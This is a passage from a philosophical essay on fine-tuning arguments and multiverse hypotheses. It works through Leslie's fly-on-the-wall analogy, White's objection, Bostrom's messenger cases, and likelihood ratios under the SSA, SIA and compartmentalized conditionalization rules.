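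Other work changes several parameters at once and finds possibly habitable universes much less like ours. Our universe began hot, with about a billion particles of light for every proton or neutron. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre (2001) studied a cold big bang, with far fewer per proton or neutron. He found that such universes could form sun-like stars with planets even if several cosmological parameters differed from ours by orders of magnitude, and he saw no obvious obstacle to intelligent life in them. These universes keep our basic laws, so they belong to Leslie's local area, and Leslie can't dismiss them as distant flies.

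The physicists Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez (2006) went further and removed the weak force from their hypothetical universe. In the sun, two protons can fuse into a deuteron only because the weak force turns one of them into a neutron. Harnik, Kribs and Perez adjusted the early universe so that it left behind plenty of deuterium, which stars could fuse with protons instead. They calculated that these stars would last for billions of years, make elements up to iron and explode as supernovae. Louis Clavelli and Raymond White objected in the same year that this universe would probably produce too little oxygen for life.

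It is hard to say whether a universe without the weak force is in the local area. It is if we think of it as our universe with the strength of one force turned down to zero, but if we think of it as a universe with different laws, it is one of the distant flies that Leslie tells us to ignore. The strength of the evidence shouldn't depend on which description we prefer. It doesn't for a marksman who would accept any fly, because he has one more fly to choose from under either description.

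All these results concern stars, planets and chemical elements, and some critics say that we don't know what forms life may take. Fumagalli replies that we don't need a precise definition of life to judge that it requires some chemical complexity, and that many universes would have none. Leslie gave a similar answer to people who imagine life in frozen hydrogen or on neutron stars: a universe that collapsed within ten seconds would contain neither. This reply works well for the most barren universes, but we learn little from it about those with plenty of unfamiliar chemistry. Some of the most striking figures for barren universes also concern how fast the early universe expanded. Leslie notes that inflation, a brief burst of accelerating expansion, might have produced a suitable rate without a delicately chosen start, though he adds that inflation may need fine-tuning of its own.

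The cosmological constant, which acts as an energy of empty space, may be the best evidence that part of the wall is bare. If it were much larger, it would drive matter apart before galaxies could form. Harnik, Kribs and Perez, who proposed a habitable universe without the weak force, still argued that no adjustment of the other parameters would allow structures such as galaxies to exist if this constant were anywhere near the Planck scale. Its actual value is about 120 orders of magnitude below that scale.

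Even here the choice of scale makes an enormous difference. The harmless values are a minute fraction of the range on an ordinary scale, but they can fill nearly all of it on a logarithmic one, because every smaller positive value is harmless too and a logarithmic scale has endless room for values near zero. For this constant, at least, physics provides the natural perspective Manson asked for. Leslie describes the constant as the sum of two components that have to cancel to better than one part in 10^50. The sum of two large, unrelated numbers has no special tendency to fall close to zero, so a scale that gives most of its length to values near zero is the wrong one.

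## Do life-permitting universes elsewhere matter if there is a multiverse?

A marksman would explain why this particular bullet hit the fly, but many random bullets would explain only why some bullet did, because firing more bullets doesn't change any one bullet's small chance of hitting. So we have to ask whether the hit is evidence for many bullets at all before asking whether distant flies weaken that evidence.

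The philosopher Roger White (2000) argued that the fact that our universe permits life is not evidence for a multiverse. He treats each big bang as the roll of a die with a huge number of sides, only one of which permits life. Rolling many dice makes it likelier that some die lands on that side. But we know specifically that our die did, and the other dice had no effect on how ours landed. White compares this to waking up sick and hearing that Adam may have got drunk last night. If Adam did, it is likelier that somebody in the room feels sick, but no likelier that White does, so White's own sickness is no evidence about Adam.

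Leslie had conceded White's premise eleven years earlier. In *World ensemble, or design*, the first chapter of *Universes*, he agrees that other universes couldn't have made it any likelier that the forces in this one would take a form that allows life. He thinks they remove the mystery all the same. You fire an arrow at random into a forest and hit Mr Brown. That is persuasive evidence that the forest is full of people, even though the others gave Mr Brown no greater chance of being hit. (The people here stand for universes, so they correspond to the bullets on the wall and not to the flies.)

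The archer's inference is good because the archer would have found out about a hit on anybody. Mr Brown is in a different position, and White thinks we are like him. If some other universe had permitted life and ours had not, other beings would be wondering about it and we wouldn't exist. We would be in the archer's position if we had once been disembodied spirits, waiting for any universe where we could have bodies.

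Leslie also denies that we were waiting spirits, but he doesn't think the argument depends on them. He imagines a mad scientist with millions of frozen human ova. For each ovum, she fishes for ten seconds with the tackle from his fish story, which can catch fish of only one length. If she catches nothing, she destroys the ovum. A boy born because she caught a fish has been extremely lucky, but he can believe her account of the millions of ova. If she tells him instead that she set aside a single ovum and fished once, he should refuse to believe her.

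In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom replies to White by appealing to symmetry. White accepts that "some universe permits life" would be evidence for a multiverse if we knew nothing more. He must then say that learning that the universe is ours cancels that evidence, and that learning it was some other universe would have strengthened it. Bostrom sees nothing about our universe that would justify the difference, because although we live in it, we could only have lived in one that permits life.

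Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, objects that the usual versions of this reply would work even without fine-tuning. Suppose chance makes some possible universes actual, and ours was as likely to be picked as any other. Then ours is five million times more likely to exist if there are five million universes than if there is one. But that would be just as true if every possible universe permitted life.

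### How the news arrives

Bostrom's chapter discusses Leslie without mentioning the fly, but it contains a parable that helps with the fly-on-the-wall analogy. In the parable, you are an angel, and God has gone away to create either one universe or many. A messenger comes back and reports that a particular universe exists. Your conclusion should depend on how the messenger learned of that universe.

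In Case 1, an informant looked at one of the universes God had made and reported that it exists. He was bound to report some universe, so you learn nothing about how many there are. In Case 2, he checked whether God had made this particular universe and found that God had. This is evidence for many universes, because the more there are, the more likely it is that any particular one is among them.

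In Case 3 he looked for a universe with observers in it and reported the one he found. Bostrom thinks this is closer to our own situation, because nobody observes a universe that has no observers. Bostrom divides the case in two. If God made sure that at least one such universe would exist (Case 3a), the report is again no evidence about the number of universes. If God did not, and each universe had only a small chance of containing observers (Case 3b), the report is evidence for many universes, because a single universe would probably have had no observers to report.

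Bostrom doesn't apply any of this to flies, but the cases transfer easily. Suppose the wall again has 1,000,000 fly-sized spots, with the lone fly in its bare patch and k flies elsewhere. We can then compare firing one random bullet with firing 5,000,000, where each bullet represents a universe.

A messenger who picks a bullet hole at random, as in Case 1, has 1 chance in 1,000,000 of picking one at the lone fly, whether there was one bullet or five million, so you learn nothing about how many were fired. If he instead goes to check on the lone fly, as in Case 2, and finds it dead, you do learn something. One bullet had 1 chance in 1,000,000 of killing it, and five million had a chance of about 99.3 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is about 993,000 to 1 in favour of many bullets. The distant flies don't affect either figure. Leslie's claim that only the local flies matter is right for somebody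 who was watching this fly all along, but that person would have had equally good evidence from watching a spot of bare plaster and seeing a bullet hit it.

In Case 3b the messenger looks for dead flies, picks one at random, and reports that it was the lone one. If there are no other flies, the ratio is 993,000 to 1 as before. If there are 499,999 others, five million bullets will have killed flies all over the wall, and he had a 1 in 500,000 chance of picking the lone fly. A single bullet had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing the lone fly for him to report, so the ratio is 2 to 1.

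### Three rules for observers

We learn about our universe from within it, not from a messenger, so we need a rule for reasoning from the fact that we are in it. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) compare three such rules in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as favouring hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under the third rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, which has few defenders, your evidence when you compare hypotheses about the world is only that somebody somewhere is in your situation.

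Their formulas give the following ratios for the wall if every life-permitting universe has the same number of observers and all the observers belong to one reference class.

| Flies elsewhere (k) | SSA | SIA | Compartmentalized conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 993,000 to 1 | 5,000,000 to 1 | 993,000 to 1 |
| 99 | 10,000 to 1 | 5,000,000 to 1 | 993,000 to 1 |
| 499,999 | 2 to 1 | 5,000,000 to 1 | 993,000 to 1 |

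SSA gives the same answers as Case 3b, and these are almost exactly the ratios for a marksman who will shoot any fly. Five million bullets are nearly certain to kill at least one fly, and a random observer then has a 1 in k+1 chance of being at the lone fly. Such a marksman would have picked the lone fly with the same probability. So on SSA the distant flies weaken the multiverse hypothesis as much as they weaken the design hypothesis. The design hypothesis can avoid this by supposing that the marksman prefers solitary flies, but the multiverse hypothesis can't, because its bullets are fired at random.

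The single bullet does badly on SSA because it would probably have hit plaster, leaving no observers, and that outcome gets no credit under the rule. If we instead assumed on both hypotheses that observers exist, the ratio would be 1 to 1 whatever k is, as in Case 3a. Schell notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober argues for this assumption, but sides with Kotzen, who disputes it.

Bostrom considers a case similar to the problem of the distant flies in a footnote to his chapter. He imagines a multiverse in which life is possible in two regions of parameter space, one broad and one very narrow. Most of its observers live in the broad region, where slightly different constants would still permit life, so this multiverse gives us no reason to expect our own universe to be fine-tuned. The narrow region corresponds to the lone fly and the broad region to a dense swarm at the far end of the wall.

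Bostrom calls the case rather artificial and doesn't think the point very important, but it matters a good deal for Leslie. If most life-permitting universes are like those in the broad region, as Leslie allowed, a multiverse that includes them makes it very unlikely that we would find ourselves where we are. In this crowded-wall case, the multiverse hypothesis still does better than the single-universe hypothesis, but only because a single universe makes our being here even less likely.

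The evidence can also count against a multiverse. Suppose there are 499,999 distant flies and each universe there has ten times as many observers as ours. Only about 1 observer in 5,000,000 would then be at the lone fly, whereas a single bullet had 1 chance in 1,000,000 of landing there, so the evidence favours the single bullet by 5 to 1. This illustrates a point made by both Schell and Isaacs and colleagues, that on SSA, living in an unusually empty universe counts against a multiverse.

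### If the bullets all land in one patch

So far the bullets have been scattered over the whole wall. But all the universes in a multiverse might share one set of basic laws and differ only in their constants. In the analogy, all five million bullets would then land in a single patch, chosen at random from 100 patches that are each the size of the local area.

It has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing our patch. If it does, some bullet is almost certain to hit the lone fly, and every observer who exists will be there. So on SSA, the probability that we are at the lone fly is about 1 in 100 under this hypothesis, which is 10,000 times the probability under a single bullet. The 1 in 100 figure doesn't depend on the number of distant flies, because if the bullets land in our patch, none of them hits a distant fly and no observers exist there.

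Leslie's advice to look only at the local area therefore works for this kind of multiverse. This is awkward for him because he had withdrawn the suggestion that the many bullets were landing near the fly. He was right to withdraw it if each patch has one fly, since clustered and scattered bullets then both give us a 1 in 100 chance of being at this one. But if 499,999 flies crowd the rest of the wall, the same evidence favours clustered bullets over scattered ones by 5,000 to 1.

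### What each rule costs

Under SIA, distant flies are irrelevant, as Leslie claims, but the reason doesn't depend on fine-tuning, so he can't use it. Firing five million bullets instead of one multiplies the expected number of observers at the lone fly by five million, and would do so even if the fly were as big as the wall. White pointed out in a 2003 postscript that an argument that works just as well when every universe permits life is not an argument from fine-tuning. He added that tighter fine-tuning would weaken the argument. Isaacs and colleagues accept the first point but correct the second, since making life rarer reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor on both hypotheses.

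Bostrom's treatment of the messenger also conflicts with SIA. He argues that the more universes with observers there are, the more likely any particular one is to exist, but the less likely the messenger is to choose that one to report, and that these two effects cancel. Once a theory makes it nearly certain that somebody exists somewhere, adding more inhabited universes gives it no further support, whereas on SIA its support keeps growing without limit.

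One of the main objections to SIA is that it supports huge worlds whatever the details of our evidence. Isaacs and colleagues offer a modest defence. The more people there are, the more likely it seems that you would be one of them, so it is fairly natural to treat your existence as evidence that there are many. They aren't happy with where this leads, but they don't think that should be decisive.

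SSA has an equally strange consequence, known as the Doomsday argument. Suppose a device has a 1 in a million chance of destroying humanity in 2200. If it fails, people will spread beyond the galaxy and last a billion years, so almost everyone will live later than you. SSA then implies that finding yourself this early should make you nearly certain that the device will destroy humanity.

The result also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Isaacs and colleagues ask about ants, pangolins and supercomputers, but the inhabitants of the universes represented by the distant flies are a harder case, since they may live under laws we can't imagine. If they don't belong in our reference class, they drop out of the calculation and the ratio on the crowded wall rises from 2 to 1 back to 993,000 to 1. Excluding them is probably Leslie's best way of keeping the distant flies out, but he would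 need a reason other than that it saves his argument. Their different physics doesn't seem to be such a reason, since they observe their universe just as we observe ours.

Under compartmentalized conditionalization, the distant flies don't matter either, but almost anything becomes evidence for a multiverse. Suppose you start by giving a one-in-a-million chance to there being 10^100 universes and otherwise believe there is only one. You then read a 410-page book of random letters. Someone is so much more likely to read that exact book if there are 10^100 universes than if there is one that, by this rule, you should now be almost certain of the multiverse.

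The rule also goes wrong in a simpler case. Suppose one of three people sees a red light if a coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. The others see green. Seeing red should make you think tails is twice as likely as heads. But somebody would see red either way, so the rule implies that you have learned nothing about the coin.

### The recent dispute

The philosopher Philip Goff has recently defended White's side. In *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, he describes a woman called Jane who was conceived by IVF. She discovers that her doctor, during a breakdown, rolled dice and fertilised the egg only because they came up double six. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have been rolling dice too. That is plainly a bad inference, and Goff thinks believers in a multiverse make the same one.

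The case is very similar to Leslie's frozen ova, where the opposite verdict seems right. Part of the difference may be that Jane has excellent reasons to think doctors almost never do this, and that a double six, with a 1 in 36 chance, doesn't take incredible luck. If her doctor had needed a one-in-a-trillion result and claimed to have tried with only one egg, it would be much less obvious that she should believe the claim.

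Goff mainly argues against one reply to White's objection. Some philosophers suggest that our universe could not have existed with different constants, in which case having many universes would make it more likely that this one exists. Goff argues that this reply isn't open to people who believe in a well-known multiverse from physics, in which universes are bubbles in a space that never stops inflating as a whole. In the version meant to explain fine-tuning, random processes set the constants of each bubble as it forms. He thinks it most natural to identify our universe with the region of space that became our bubble, and that region could easily have ended up with different constants and no life.

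This looks right, but Isaacs and colleagues don't need that way of avoiding White's conclusion. They take the evidence to be "I am in a universe that contains fine-tuned life", and they reject his conclusion under all three rules. They think he confuses a physical chance with a reasonable degree of belief. Suppose there is either one universe or two, labelled on the outside where their inhabitants can't see. The chance that Universe One has life is the same in both cases. But an inhabitant doesn't know which label his universe has, so it doesn't follow that he should give "my universe has life" the same probability in both cases.

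Goff also objects to arguments that start from one's own existence. He says there are infinitely many people who might have existed, so no finite number of universes makes it any more likely that I would be among the actual ones. This is a serious problem for the natural defence of SIA, but a less serious one for the other two rules, which require only that you are more likely to observe something if there are some observers than if there are none.

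Isaacs and colleagues also prove two theorems meant to cover rules that nobody has thought of yet. Both assume that universes get their properties independently, and that our evidence depends only on what our own universe is like. The first shows that any rule meeting a few modest conditions favours a multiverse over a single universe, as long as the number of universes is smaller than 1 divided by the probability that a universe has life. On the wall with no distant flies, the theorem covers up to 999,999 bullets. With 499,999 distant flies, a bullet has a one in two chance of hitting a fly, so the theorem applies only to fewer than two universes and doesn't cover any multiverse.

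The second theorem has no such limit, but it needs another assumption, namely that if every universe had life, our evidence would not favour there being only one. This assumption can fail. On SSA, it fails when the distant universes are ten times as populous as ours, which is how the evidence could favour the single bullet.
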